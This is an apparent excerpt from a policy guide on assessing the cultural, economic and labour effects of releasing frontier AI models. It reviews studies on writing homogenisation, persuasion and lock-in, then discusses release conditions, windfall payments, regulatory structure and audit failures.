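The right target probably depends on the request. Someone who asks what Egyptians think about divorce needs an accurate account of both majority and minority views. An Egyptian woman who asks whether she should get divorced needs advice that fits her own values, which may differ from those of most Egyptians, and the model can ask her about them. Someone who asks how to vote on a divorce law may be best served by a fair account of both sides. Evaluators could test each kind of request separately and have people from the country, including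 members of its minorities, judge the answers.

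## Estimating how use of a model changes culture

Even if a model gives an Egyptian woman advice about divorce that fits her values, years of such conversations could change how she and her neighbours think about marriage. Because this change happens in people, researchers have to compare people who use a model with similar people who don't. Tests of the model's answers and value profiles can't detect it. Most of the researchers' experiments last less than an hour, so they know much more about immediate effects than about lasting ones.

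### Writing suggestions

An assistant that completes people's sentences suggests the words its model rates as most probable. If the model learned mostly from Western text, its suggestions are often Western. The writer accepts them with one keystroke and keeps writing.

*AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha, 2024) reports an experiment in which 60 Indians and 58 Americans wrote four short texts in English. Three were about a favourite food, a public figure and a festival, and the fourth was an email asking for leave from work. A random group in each country received suggestions from OpenAI's GPT-4o, which always suggested pizza or sushi first for the food and Christmas first for the festival.

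The researchers converted each text into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its content and style, and measured how similar the embeddings were. The average similarity between Indian and American texts was 0.48 when neither group had suggestions and 0.54 when both did, a rise of 0.44 standard deviations. Similarity rose by 0.22 standard deviations when only the Indians had suggestions and by 0.12 when only the Americans did.

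The suggestions changed more than mentions of pizza and Christmas. A simple program using only the email's text correctly identified whether the writer was Indian or American 83% of the time when people wrote without suggestions, but 60% of the time when they wrote with them. Indians who described the festival of Diwali without suggestions mentioned worshipping the goddess Laxmi, while those who had suggestions wrote more about gifts and family gatherings.

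The result is less certain than its published significance tests imply. Agarwal and colleagues treated 6,960 pairs of texts as independent, although they all came from 118 people. Jo and Raghavan (2026), in *Incentives Shape How Humans Co-Create with Generative AI*, point out that this kind of test understates the uncertainty, and use a method that corrects for it. The experiment also doesn't show whether the Indian participants wrote differently the next day. A developer could repeat the experiment before release with a few hundred people, and bring them back a month later to write without the assistant.

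Some evidence suggests a lasting change in speech. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) describes a study of about 740,000 hours of podcasts and 360,000 academic talks. Words that ChatGPT overuses, such as "delve" and "meticulous", became more common after its release than the researchers estimated they would have been without it. *Model Misalignment and Language Change* (2025) found a more moderate shift in unscripted speech and could not establish the cause, since some of these words may already have been spreading.

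*When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) notes that showing a loss of variety requires evidence that people's use of competing alternatives has become less diverse. A rise in "delve" is not enough, because speakers who start using it but keep using "dig into" and "explore" have more words than before. A developer can list the words a new model uses unusually often before release, but can only find out afterwards whether people adopt them.

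### Variety in answers and creative work

If a million people ask one model for a story idea and it keeps giving similar answers, their stories may become more alike. Switching to another model may not make the stories much more varied. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) asked more than 70 models 100 open-ended questions, 50 times each. For the 25 models they report in detail, a model's answers to the same question had an average similarity above 0.8 in 79% of cases. Answers from different models had an average similarity between 0.71 and 0.82.

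Those numbers should be compared with a baseline, because two answers to the same question share a subject and format even when their ideas differ. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) found that 20% to 32% of pairs of answers with different ideas also scored above 0.8. The pairs in the original study did so two to three times as often, so some of the repetition is real. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 models for a metaphor about time, 80.5% of the answers compared it to a river, but changing the prompt reliably increased variety.

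Neither study collected human answers. *AI and Its Impact on Creativity and Diversity* (2026) compared AI-generated ideas with human ones and found the AI-generated ideas less varied in all five of its datasets, though the models were GPT-3 and GPT-4, which are now old.

How people use a model's answers matters as much as the answers themselves. *Human diversity fuels collective creativity that large language models cannot simulate* (Dong and Yakura, 2026) describes an experiment in which native and non-native speakers of English wrote metaphors. Some worked alone, some received ideas from AI, and some used AI to help explain a metaphor of their own. The table shows how similar each metaphor was on average to the others in its group, so a higher number means less variety.

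| Writers | No AI | AI supplied ideas | AI refined the writer's own idea |
|---|---|---|---|
| Native speakers | 0.421 | 0.457 | 0.426 |
| Non-native speakers | 0.398 | 0.451 | 0.409 |

AI ideas reduced variety in both groups, while AI refinement had little effect on the metaphors. But when Dong and Yakura included the AI-polished explanations, refinement reduced variety too. The writers kept their own ideas and expressed them in a more uniform style.

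*Dynamics of Collective Diversity in Human-AI Co-Creation for Creative Tasks* (Nguyen, Tschiatschek and colleagues, 2026) reports a different result for AI ideas. People who took ideas from AI but did all the writing themselves produced more varied scientific hypotheses than people working alone, and only slightly less varied stories. One likely reason for the difference is that metaphors are short, so accepting an idea settles most of the text, whereas a story leaves the writer much more to decide.

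Nguyen and colleagues also show how to estimate the effect on a whole population:

variety = (1 − x)²H + x²A + 2x(1 − x)C

Here x is the share of people who use the model. H is the average difference between two unaided works, A is the average difference between two AI-assisted works, and C is the average difference between an unaided work and an AI-assisted one. Suppose H is 0.60, A is 0.50 and C is 0.65.

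| Share of people using the model | Variety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0.60 |
| 25% | 0.61 |
| 50% | 0.60 |
| 75% | 0.56 |
| 100% | 0.50 |

AI-assisted works add variety at first and reduce it only once they dominate. Several of the curves Nguyen and colleagues measured have this shape. A study of early users could therefore miss the later loss.

They then tried to predict the variety in a setting without data on people working in it. They used results from other settings, the variety of the model's own output, and an estimate of how strongly that way of working pulls people towards it. This forecast had roughly half the error of one based only on the share of users. A developer could make such a forecast before release, but the method has been tried on only two kinds of task, and the researchers simulated adoption by mixing texts instead of observing who chose to use AI.

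Incentives also affect how much AI makes people's writing alike. Jo and Raghavan had 200 people write short stories and 400 write advertisements for a camera, with or without AI. Texts written with AI were significantly more alike in 19 of 28 comparisons. Offering a bonus for originality made the AI-assisted advertisements more varied on six of seven measures, but they were still less varied than advertisements written without AI. A trial that pays a flat fee may therefore give too high an estimate for novelists, who have good reason to stand out, but a fairly accurate one for routine office writing.

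### Shifts of opinion

A model can influence opinions through which arguments it shows people. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views* (Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues, 2023), 1,506 people wrote about whether social media is good for society. Some used an assistant that favoured one side, and in a later survey their views had moved towards that side. *Reactive Writers* (2026) suggests that this happens because people considered only the ideas the assistant offered, even though they accepted only those they agreed with.

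Conversation is more persuasive than a written message. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), talking with GPT-4o changed British people's political views 41% more than reading a message it had written, and 36% to 42% of the conversation's effect remained a month later. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports sizable effects on behaviour.

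In all these experiments the researchers chose the topic, but most users rarely discuss politics with a chatbot. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) studied more ordinary use in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, giving 3,160 American voters a chatbot for everyday tasks. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of a universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject fitted naturally into the conversation. Another group used an unmodified chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

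Eight weeks of hidden persuasion moved opinion by 0.034 standard deviations, while the single open conversation moved it by 0.36. In a referendum, these effects would be about 1 and 21 percentage points. Four in ten people in the hidden persuasion group never encountered the subject. Even among those who heard the chatbot's arguments, the estimated effect was only 0.068 standard deviations.

An assessor who forecast the effect of everyday use from the single conversation would have been wrong by a factor of ten. The assessor could make a better forecast by multiplying the effect of a conversation by how often such conversations happen. If one conversation moves opinion by 0.36 standard deviations and one user in fifty has such a conversation, the average shift across all users is about 0.007 standard deviations. The developer can measure the effect before release and take the frequency from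 its records of how people used earlier models.

Velez and colleagues tested a deliberate campaign on one issue. A model that nobody has told to persuade, but that leans the same way on hundreds of subjects for years, might have a larger effect or none. An eight-week trial is too short to show which.

### Feedback and lock-in

People learn from models, and developers train new models partly on what people write. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) argues that this loop could make a population converge on a false belief and hold on to it.

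In their mathematical model, people estimate some quantity from their own experience and tell an AI what they think. The AI combines their estimates and reports the result to everyone. Each person treats this report as fresh evidence, although it already includes their own opinion, so they count that opinion twice. They become more confident, and the AI passes the added confidence on. The group fails to settle on the truth when:

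number of users × the AI's trust in users × users' trust in the AI > 1

A trust of 0.1 means giving someone's estimate a tenth of the weight they claim for it. With 100 users and a trust of 0.1 in each direction, the product of the number of users and the two trust values is exactly 1. If both trust values rise to 0.11, the product is 1.21 and the group goes wrong.

With 100 million users, a trust of just over 0.0001 in each direction would be enough for lock-in. Qiu and colleagues point out that people tend to give each opinion less weight as a group grows, so a large population doesn't automatically meet the condition. Nobody has measured these trust values for a real model, so the formula explains how lock-in could happen but can't be used to predict it. The formula is about questions that have a true answer, and it applies to moral values only by analogy.

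The researchers also had 100 AI agents repeatedly consult an AI authority about four contested topics. The agents converged on an extreme view each time. But one small OpenAI model played all the agents and the authority, so they may have agreed more readily than people would.

Their evidence from real users consists of about 838,000 conversations on a site that gave access to ChatGPT. The variety of moral, political and religious ideas in users' messages took a downward turn at each of three model updates. Over the whole period, however, variety fell among GPT-4 users and rose among GPT-3.5 users. When the researchers followed the most active individuals, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after updates, but only two of these results were statistically significant. The researchers call the evidence early-stage and ask for randomised trials.

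No test before release can measure a feedback loop that runs through several generations of models. After an update, however, a developer can test one cycle of the loop by keeping a random group of users on the old version for a few months and comparing the variety of ideas in the two groups' messages.

### Economic values

Researchers know far less about how AI changes the standing of paid work, craft and authorship. Velez and colleagues asked one closely related question, whether everyone should be guaranteed enough income to live on, which bears on how far income should depend on work. Answers to the set of questions that included it barely changed in eight weeks. But the chatbot was arguing about a policy, so the experiment can't show how people come to regard work after handing much of their own to a machine.

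Evidence on craft and authorship is fragmentary. Agarwal and colleagues cite earlier studies in which writing suggestions left people less satisfied and less inclined to see the text as their own. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, judges who didn't know how each metaphor was made gave higher ratings to writers who had used AI ideas. That gives writers a reason to use them, but the ratings don't show how much credit readers would give an author who admitted it. Jo and Raghavan found that people with more experience of AI kept more of its text, which may be because experience changes habits or because people who like to delegate use AI more.

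An assessor could measure some cultural changes directly. Suppose readers see the same translated chapter, labelled at random as the work of a human translator or an AI model, and offer an average of $20 for the book with the first label and $12 with the second. The $8 difference is a rough measure of how much they value a person's work. If it fell to $3 over two years, human translation might have lost some of its standing, or readers might have stopped expecting mistakes in AI translations. Asking readers to explain their offers would help to distinguish these possibilities. The assessor could also ask translators, for example, whether they would advise their children to enter the profession.

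Before a release, such surveys can only provide a baseline of what readers think. But they are cheap, and researchers cannot collect that baseline after the release.

### Trials, simulated populations and scenarios

Small trials are the most direct way to forecast cultural effects. Developers can check a forecast by publishing it and then releasing the model in stages. If they choose at random which regions get the model first, later differences between regions with and without it are probably due to the model. The comparison will still miss part of the effect, because people without access read what users write.

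Researchers who look for such differences in online text need to account for text length. Liu and Shu (2026), in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization*, re-examined a finding by Liu that conservatives' comments on Reddit had become more alike after late 2022, while liberals' comments had changed far less. When they replaced each comment with a random one of similar length, the difference between the two groups was still 81% as large, so most of the apparent change had come from the length of the comments. Anyone comparing texts from before and after a release can run the same check with little effort.

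Simulating users is faster than running a trial, since an assessor can have a model simulate thousands of them overnight. Dong and Yakura tested how realistic this is by giving models the backgrounds of their real participants. The most varied simulated group was only 75.3% as varied as people writing without AI. Turning up the randomness helped up to a point, beyond which 14% of one model's output was gibberish. If the simulated users are too similar to begin with, an assessor may badly misjudge how much variety there is to lose. Before trusting a simulation, an assessor should check that it can reproduce the results of a human experiment the model has not seen.

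Philosophers of technology write scenarios to explore how a technology might slowly change morality. In a method that Marianne Boenink, Tsjalling Swierstra and Dirk Stemerding published in 2010, the writer describes people's present moral beliefs, works out what arguments a new technology would provoke, and judges how people might plausibly settle them. Such changes have happened before, as when doctors and lawmakers redefined death after ventilators made it possible to keep a body breathing when the brain had stopped working.

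A scenario for the legal-advice model might begin with tenants routinely arguing their own cases. Judges could come to expect this, and people might see hiring a lawyer as a sign of a weak case. Or a human lawyer might become a mark of respect that clients pay extra for. Nobody can reliably estimate how likely these scenarios are, but the writers can name early signs and when they should appear, such as a fall in the share of tenants with lawyers within two years, and drop a scenario whose signs don't appear. If a second team writes an opposing scenario, readers are less likely to think the first is probable just because it is vivid.

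### Evidence that AI can widen variety

Some ways of using AI increase variety. In *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025), people's ideas became more diverse after an AI asked them questions instead of making suggestions. Nguyen and colleagues found that, in most settings, drawing on five models and a range of personas preserved more variety than using one model. Developers can make both changes before release, so a poor result in a trial is often a reason to redesign the product.

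AI translation may also bring more people's ideas into circulation. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, 84 of the 228 non-native speakers who used AI chose to work in their own language and have the AI translate the result. Their metaphors were slightly more varied than those of the other writers who used AI, though they may have differed from those writers to begin with. Non-native speakers who wrote without AI produced even more varied metaphors.

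For small languages, most of the evidence is about tools. Te Hiku Media, a Māori broadcaster in New Zealand, has built speech recognition for the Māori language using recordings from its own community. Tools like this make it easier to transcribe archives and use the language on a phone. Finding out whether more children speak Māori as a result would take years of household surveys.

### When change is a loss

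One objection is that cultures have always changed, often for the better, so an assessor who finds that two groups now write more alike has not found any harm. English took thousands of words from French after 1066, and few speakers regret this. An Indian writer who picks up American phrasing may find it useful with American clients.

Similarity scores can measure how much writing has changed, but to call the change a loss, someone has to say what has gone and who misses it. A developer could test this by offering Indian writers two equally good assistants, one tuned to Indian English and one to American English. If most choose the American one, they may like the style. If most choose the Indian one, the earlier drift toward American English probably came from having no alternative.

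Sensible individual decisions can add up to a result that few people want. In Dong and Yakura's experiment, each writer could get a better rating by using AI ideas, but the group's work became less varied. Similarly, parents who speak English to their children may help them find work, yet most of those parents may be sorry if the family's language dies out. An assessor should therefore ask people about the shared outcome as well as their own choice, and give extra weight to losses that are hard to reverse, such as the loss of a language.

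People within a culture also disagree about whether a change is good. If conversations with a model weaken the custom of arranged marriage, some parents will regret the change and some daughters will be relieved. An assessor who consults only community leaders will probably hear about the loss, so assessors need to ask the daughters separately and in private.

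## Turning the findings into a release decision

By the end of an assessment, a reviewer may know that the legal-advice model will save tenants money, gives worse answers in Tagalog and could deprive junior lawyers of their training. Whoever decides on the release has several choices between ignoring these findings and blocking the release. Stronger responses need better evidence because they do more damage if they are mistaken.

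### From publication to refusal

| Response | Evidence it needs | Cost of a wrong call |
|---|---|---|
| Publish the findings | Methods and ranges that outsiders can check | A bad forecast misleads people, for example by putting students off law |
| Require a written answer | A specific finding that the developer could explain or correct | Staff time on both sides |
| Attach conditions | A measured problem, and a reason to think the condition would reduce it | Higher prices, or a developer that drops a country or language |
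| Delay the release | Something definite that will change during the delay | Users lose the benefits for that time |
| Refuse the release | A large marginal harm that no condition would reduce | Users lose the benefits for good, and rivals may cause the harm anyway |

A forecast that trainee hiring will fall by between 0% and 10% is worth publishing, but it is too vague to justify refusing release. Requiring the developer to respond to the findings works best when the response is due before release and a named executive must sign it. The developer might explain, for example, that its model's Tagalog answers are weak because the training data included little Philippine case law, and say when it will add more.

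Delaying a release for the sake of the people who would lose from it makes sense if:

chance of the loss × amount the delay would prevent > benefit that users lose by waiting

Suppose the model would save tenants $100 million a month. A three-month delay would then cost them $300 million. Law firms could use the time to set up new training, which would prevent $400 million of losses to junior lawyers if hiring did fall. The delay is worthwhile only if hiring is more than 75% likely to fall. If the probability is 24%, as it is for the five-step path from the model to fewer lawyers, the delay prevents an expected loss of only $96 million. Distributional weights could still justify the delay, but they would have to favour junior lawyers over tenants.

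A reviewer might also want to delay the release to gather more evidence. That is worthwhile only if some possible result would change the decision. A two-week test of the Tagalog answers might justify holding back the Tagalog version, but not the English one.

Refusing to approve a release is hardest to justify when rivals already sell similar models. It is easier to justify when the developer plans to publish the weights, because publication can't be undone, while a developer who was wrongly refused can still publish later.

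### Conditions a reviewer could attach

Developers should meet conditions before release where possible. AI Now Institute's *Lessons from the FDA for AI* (2024) argues that drug companies have a strong motive to obey the law because they can't sell without approval, whereas rich technology firms often budget for fines. Even the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has less influence once a drug is on sale. Carpenter and Ezell's *An FDA for AI?* (2024) cites a study of drugs approved in 2008, which found that five years later companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 commitments to do further studies.

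A staged release limits how many people a mistake can affect. Drug companies test new medicines on small groups before large ones, and Anthropic has limited its most permissive models to vetted users. The developer of the legal-advice model could start in three countries and add others if error rates stay low. But the developer would probably start with rich countries, so a reviewer might require the first group to include places with few lawyers. Reviewers also can't use hiring data to decide when to end a stage that lasts a few weeks, because hiring changes too slowly.

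A 1997 amendment to Quebec's language law required companies to offer software in French, with equivalent technical features, unless no French version existed. A rule on the quality of AI answers in neglected languages could have a similar loophole. A developer told to improve its Tagalog answers or stop offering them may stop. A reviewer could instead set a date for the improvement and let the service continue until then with a clear warning, as long as the service is better than the advice people can already get.

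Cheaper access has a precedent in American telecommunications. When regulators approved Comcast's takeover of the broadcaster NBCUniversal in 2011, they required Comcast to offer broadband to poor families for about $10 a month. An AI developer could make access cheaper for speakers of languages that use more tokens by charging the same price per document in every language. Suppose one document in 100 is in Khmer, the rest are in English, and the Khmer document takes 3.24 times as many tokens as the same text in English. A single price would raise the same revenue as per-token pricing if English speakers paid 2.2% more and Khmer speakers paid 68% less. The price would have to rise further if it attracted many more Khmer speakers.

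Developers could also share usage data with statistical agencies. ARI (2025) proposed that the agencies fill gaps in their data through secure partnerships with companies. In its June economic policy framework, Anthropic (2026) supports requiring AI labs, including itself, to report how people use their models and how this affects workers. A reviewer could ask for monthly counts by task, language and region, with the new model listed separately. The reviewer needs little evidence of harm to set this condition, because it puts little burden on developers and can't keep anyone from using the model.

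### Payments and the windfall clause

*The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) contains the best-known proposal for paying people who lose from AI. A company would voluntarily make a binding promise, early on, to give away part of any extremely large profits it later earned. The money would be used to benefit humanity broadly, with particular attention to harm from the AI that produced the profits, and could pay for retraining.

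The amount depends on the company's profits as a share of gross world product, the value of everything the world produces in a year.

| Part of profits, as a share of gross world product | Share the company gives away |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | 0% |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Above 10% | 50% |

O'Keefe and colleagues give the example of a company that earns $5 trillion in profit in 2060, when gross world product is $268 trillion. It owes 1% of its profits between $268 billion and $2.68 trillion, or about $24 billion, and 20% of the remaining $2.32 trillion, or $464 billion. The total of $488 billion is just under 10% of its profits.

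When the company makes the promise, the expected cost is much lower than what it might eventually pay. If the company has a 1% chance of reaching such profits and discounts future payments at 10% a year, the expected cost in 2019 is about $650 million, roughly 60% more than the largest corporate cash donor gave in 2015. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that American company law should therefore allow the promise, because courts judge such decisions by what directors knew at the time.

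One objection to the clause is that governments should tax the profits instead. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that taxation may be better overall, but point out that a clause needs the agreement of individual companies rather than a political majority. It can also send money across borders, which most taxes don't. They worry more that companies would avoid paying through loopholes or clever accounting. *Democratising AI* (2023) treats the clause as a middle way among methods of sharing AI profits. It also asks whether people whose work trained a model should receive further payment as the model keeps earning money.

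The windfall clause would pay out too late to work as a condition on a single release. A company would owe nothing until its annual profits passed about $120 billion, or 0.1% of today's gross world product of roughly $120 trillion, and a translator could lose her income long before then.

A levy on sales could pay sooner. Germany has charged levies on recording equipment since 1965 to compensate artists for private copying, without requiring them to prove each copy. If 20,000 translators each lost $10,000 a year, an annual levy of $5 on each of 40 million subscriptions would cover their losses. The fund would still need rules for deciding who had lost work because of AI. Anthropic lists levies on AI use among possible sources of revenue if unemployment exceeds historical peaks, and says it is willing to pay its fair share. But it doesn't yet advocate a particular tax, and Windfall Trust's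 *Brief #14* notes that the company has not promised to give the public any of its stock.

### Three ways to combine the impacts

Decision-makers can convert all the impacts into one net figure, list them in a table and use judgement to weigh them, or set minimum standards that no gain elsewhere can offset. The method they choose can determine the decision. In this invented example, the developer can release the legal-advice model now or improve its Tagalog answers first.

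| Impact in the first year | Release now | Improve it first |
|---|---|---|
| Tenants | +$1,000 million | +$800 million |
| Junior lawyers | −$450 million | −$400 million |
| Owners of law firms and the developer | +$200 million | +$150 million |
| Total in money | +$750 million | +$550 million |
| Tagalog answers with a serious error | 20% | 6% |

Before counting the errors, releasing now is better by $200 million. If people ask 2 million legal questions in Tagalog a year, improving the model prevents 280,000 serious errors. By net figure, improving it first is therefore better only if an average error costs more than about $714. A wrongful eviction costs far more and a badly worded letter far less, so researchers would have to find out how common each is. Calculating a net figure makes the assumed cost of an error explicit, but it is hard to do the same for the decline of a language, and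 the total doesn't show who bears the losses.

A table of impacts by group avoids false precision and leaves the decision to someone with political authority. But officials can reach almost any conclusion from a table. Two Norwegian bodies, for example, applied the same criteria to maize 1507 and disagreed. If decision-makers had to publish their reasons, including which group's loss they accepted and why, voters could at least judge the choice.

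Minimum standards are more predictable. *Certified Safe* (2024) proposes such a scheme for frontier AI, modelled mainly on how American regulators certify aircraft. During training, the regulator lists the requirements for release, and the developer plans experiments to show that the model meets each one. Good results on one requirement can't make up for failing another. If the model meets them all, the regulator issues a document stating how the developer may deploy it and what the developer must do afterwards.

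If the limit were 10% serious errors in every language, the developer would have to improve its Tagalog answers before release, however much English speakers would lose by waiting. This protects small groups whose losses hardly affect the total across all users. But if Tagalog speakers now rely on advice that is wrong 30% of the time, they would be better off with the flawed model, and the limit would keep them from having it. If reviewers instead accept anything better than what people have now, developers may keep offering poorer groups a worse service.

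A sensible combination would set minimum standards for a few things evaluators can measure in the model, such as serious errors and the price of processing the same document in different languages. Officials could judge the effects on wages and culture from a table, which would include a net figure for the effects that have a clear money value.

### One regulator or two

Under *approval regulation*, a company must test a product, and a regulator uses the results to decide whether to allow it. Carpenter and Ezell explain that the tests and the regulator's veto reinforce each other. Companies test more thoroughly because they need permission, and even a profitable drug company wants to keep the regulator's trust because its newest products usually earn the most.

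They also explain why frontier AI currently fits this system poorly. A drug is a fixed molecule, but customers can retrain a model or connect it to other software, so it is unclear when a changed model needs new approval. Drug regulators know to look for liver damage and can estimate how often it happens, but nobody can yet list all the harms from AI or assign probabilities to many of them. Tests also tend to cover what people have already imagined. Stress tests before the 2008 financial crisis, for example, did not include a severe enough fall in house prices.

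These problems are worse for social effects, because no trial before release can cover the whole labour market. A veto over wage effects would therefore be approval regulation without adequate tests. Blocking a release over language quality or price would be easier to defend, because evaluators can measure both.

A single regulator would have one set of documents and one deadline, and could see when a safety measure harms a particular group. But it might neglect its work on social impacts. Biber (2009), in *Too Many Things to Do*, argues that agencies with several goals tend to do badly on those that are hard to measure. However, *Unpacking the Effects of Competing Mandates on Agency Performance* warns that dividing conflicting missions within an agency can also lead to neglected goals or poor coordination.

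France tried dividing the work within one body. According to the campaigning news site Inf'OGM (2021), the High Council for Biotechnologies, created in 2008, had a scientific committee for environmental risks and another committee for economic, ethical and social questions, which by 2021 had been without a chair for four years. The government said in an answer published by the Assemblée nationale that the council had not fully met its aims, and pointed to its many resignations. A draft order from the French government (2021) replaced the council with the national health and safety agency in part of the environmental code. This suggests that establishing a social committee in law isn't enough to make it work, though it doesn't show that a separate body would have done better.

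The most promising arrangement for frontier AI is probably a separate social assessor with its own budget and a legal right to see the same documents as the safety reviewer. The safety reviewer could keep the veto over hazards, while the assessor could demand answers, enforce the few minimum standards and advise ministers on everything else. The two would have to consult each other on who can use a model. For example, if the safety reviewer limits a medical model to approved hospitals, the assessor should check whether rural clinics can get approval.

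### Proposals to slow deployment for the sake of jobs

In 2026 several company heads and researchers proposed protecting workers by slowing the use of AI. Jamie Dimon, head of the bank JPMorgan Chase, said at Davos in January that he would welcome government bans on replacing masses of workers with AI (Fortune, 2026). In February he gave the example of self-driving trucks, which he said would save lives and fuel, but not enough to outweigh the harm of ending so many drivers' jobs at once (Fortune, 2026). He prefers local agreements between governments and employers to sweeping federal rules (Fortune, 2026).

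Phasing in the trucks would help drivers, since some would retire before losing their jobs, but more people could die in crashes. Suppose a fully self-driving fleet would prevent 1,000 deaths a year. If companies introduced the trucks in ten equal yearly steps, starting with a tenth of the fleet, there would be 4,500 more deaths than with immediate adoption. Someone who supports phasing in a technology should therefore say how the delay would affect other people as well as workers.

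Anthropic's June framework ties its proposals to the American unemployment rate. At about 5%, Anthropic proposes giving people investment accounts and offering insurance to workers who have to take lower-paid jobs. At about 10%, it would support extending unemployment benefits and using regulations and incentives to manage how fast companies displace workers. Anthropic wants the rules to apply to every firm, because one that slowed down alone would lose customers to the others. The framework discusses the rollout of AI and the displacement of workers, although Windfall Trust describes this as support for slowing AI development.

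According to PBS News' *Anthropic CEO says AI industry needs to give safety measures time to catch up* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slowdown to allow an extra year or two of work on alignment before models reach critical levels of capability. Such a slowdown might give workers time to adapt, but its length would depend on safety research. In EconoTimes' *Amodei Says Employment Risks May Shape U.S. AI Deployment Pace* (2026), a brief report from December, Amodei said that risks to jobs may limit how fast the United States deploys AI, but he opposed a pause by the American industry alone.

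Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) uses "brakes" for measures that slow and scrutinise the automation of work without discouraging AI use in general. Illinois, for example, passed laws in 2025 against using AI in place of community college teachers and mental health professionals. Bills in several states would make employers assess the effects of automation before introducing new technology that changes core jobs. The framework also includes "steers" towards less vulnerable work, "buffers" such as unemployment insurance, and "shifts" such as a shorter working week.

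Restricting employers is more precise than delaying a release. Tenants could use the legal-advice model at once, while large law firms would have to assess its effects before cutting staff. But restricting dismissals doesn't help graduates whom firms never hire, and a ban on AI counselling may hurt people who can't find a human counsellor.

In *Building pro-worker artificial intelligence*, Acemoglu, Autor and Johnson (2026) favour technology that makes workers' skills more valuable. A developer could follow this advice by building a tool that shows trainee lawyers how to improve their own drafts. This might protect their training better than delaying the release by a few months.

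The labour-market evidence by mid-2026 did not justify a general slowdown. Fortune (2026) reported in July that Anthropic's economist Peter McCrory had so far seen no significant effect of AI on the American labour market, and that unemployment was 4.2% in June. Huamani (2026) reports in *Anthropic just proposed taxing itself to pay for the jobs its AI destroys* that Anthropic has committed an initial $200 million to research on AI and jobs.

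Unemployment is a poor trigger on its own, however. Windfall Trust points out that it may rise only after hiring has fallen and people have left the workforce. Suppose 95 people have jobs and five are looking for one. If three of the five give up, the unemployment rate falls from 5% to 2.1%, although nobody has found work. The rate can also rise for reasons unrelated to AI, as it did in the 2020 pandemic, when it passed 10%. Anthropic's framework recommends watching workforce participation, underemployment, wages and labour's share of income as well.

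### Forecasts, triggers and revision

Reviewers can learn from a release only if they record their forecasts beforehand. They should also decide in advance which results would make them act, since a developer with millions of paying customers will find reasons to wait. For the legal-advice model, the record might look like this.

| Measure | Forecast | Trigger | Agreed response |
|---|---|---|---|
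| Tagalog answers with a serious error | 4% to 8% | Above 10% two months running | The developer suspends Tagalog legal advice until it fixes the problem |
| Trainee hiring after a year, compared with similar countries without the model | Fall of 0% to 4% | Fall of more than 8% | The developer adds no more countries, and a training fund starts paying |
| Tenants' letters to landlords written in Tagalog, now 60% | 55% to 60% | Below 50% | The language authority investigates |

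Requiring two bad months reduces false alarms. If the true error rate is 8% and reviewers check 200 answers a month, chance alone will push the measured rate above 10% in about one month in eight. The probability of this happening in both of two given months is less than 2%. But waiting for the second month lets a real problem last longer, so a very dangerous error should trigger action at once.

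Reviewers can score forecasts that include a probability. A common measure, the Brier score, is the square of the difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A forecast of 70% scores 0.09 if the event happens and 0.49 if it doesn't. Someone who always says 50% scores 0.25, so forecasters with a higher average would have done better by always saying 50%. The scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* have no probabilities, but reviewers can still compare them with later figures.

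After approving a drug, the FDA can require further studies, change its label or take it off the market. An AI regulator could have similar powers, but the unfinished drug studies show that it would also need a way to enforce deadlines. It could grant permission that expires unless the developer delivers the follow-up data. It could also refuse to review a developer's next model until it has the data on the last one. The second option would be a powerful incentive because frontier developers release models so often, though it shouldn't hold up an urgent safety fix.

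Revising a decision can also mean removing conditions. If trainee hiring holds up for two years, the developer should be able to stop paying into the training fund. Anthropic expects to phase out some of its proposed measures if high unemployment becomes permanent, because policies that tie income to a job could then do harm.

### How assessments fail, and the signs

*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) describes several ways that audits of algorithms go wrong. Self-assessments and paid audits involve conflicts of interest, and companies can ignore the results or use them as publicity. For example, the facial recognition company Clearview AI claimed that it was "100% accurate across all demographic groups" when tested with a civil liberties group's method, but that method did not address the legal and ethical problems with how the company had collected people's photographs.

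| Failure | Sign |
|---|---|
| Box-ticking | The text would fit the previous model equally well, and no result could have counted against the release |
| Assessment after the decision | The developer had fixed the launch date, price and countries before the work began |
| Developer judging itself | The executive responsible for the launch also approves the assessment, or can stop an auditor from publishing |
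| Measuring what is convenient | There are detailed scores for English answers but almost nothing on jobs or other languages |
| Token consultation | The report says how many people took part, but not what they asked for or what changed |
| Ignored findings | No named person has to respond, and the problems reappear in the next assessment |

Raji and colleagues recommend clear standards, auditors who are selected and paid independently, access to data and systems, and published reports. For example, a developer could pay into a common fund and let a public body choose the auditor.

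An assessment may lead to no changes because the release was already good, but if ten in a row lead to none, either the developer is unusually careful or nobody is using the results. An outsider can find out which by asking the developer to name a price, language or launch date that it changed because of an early draft of an assessment.
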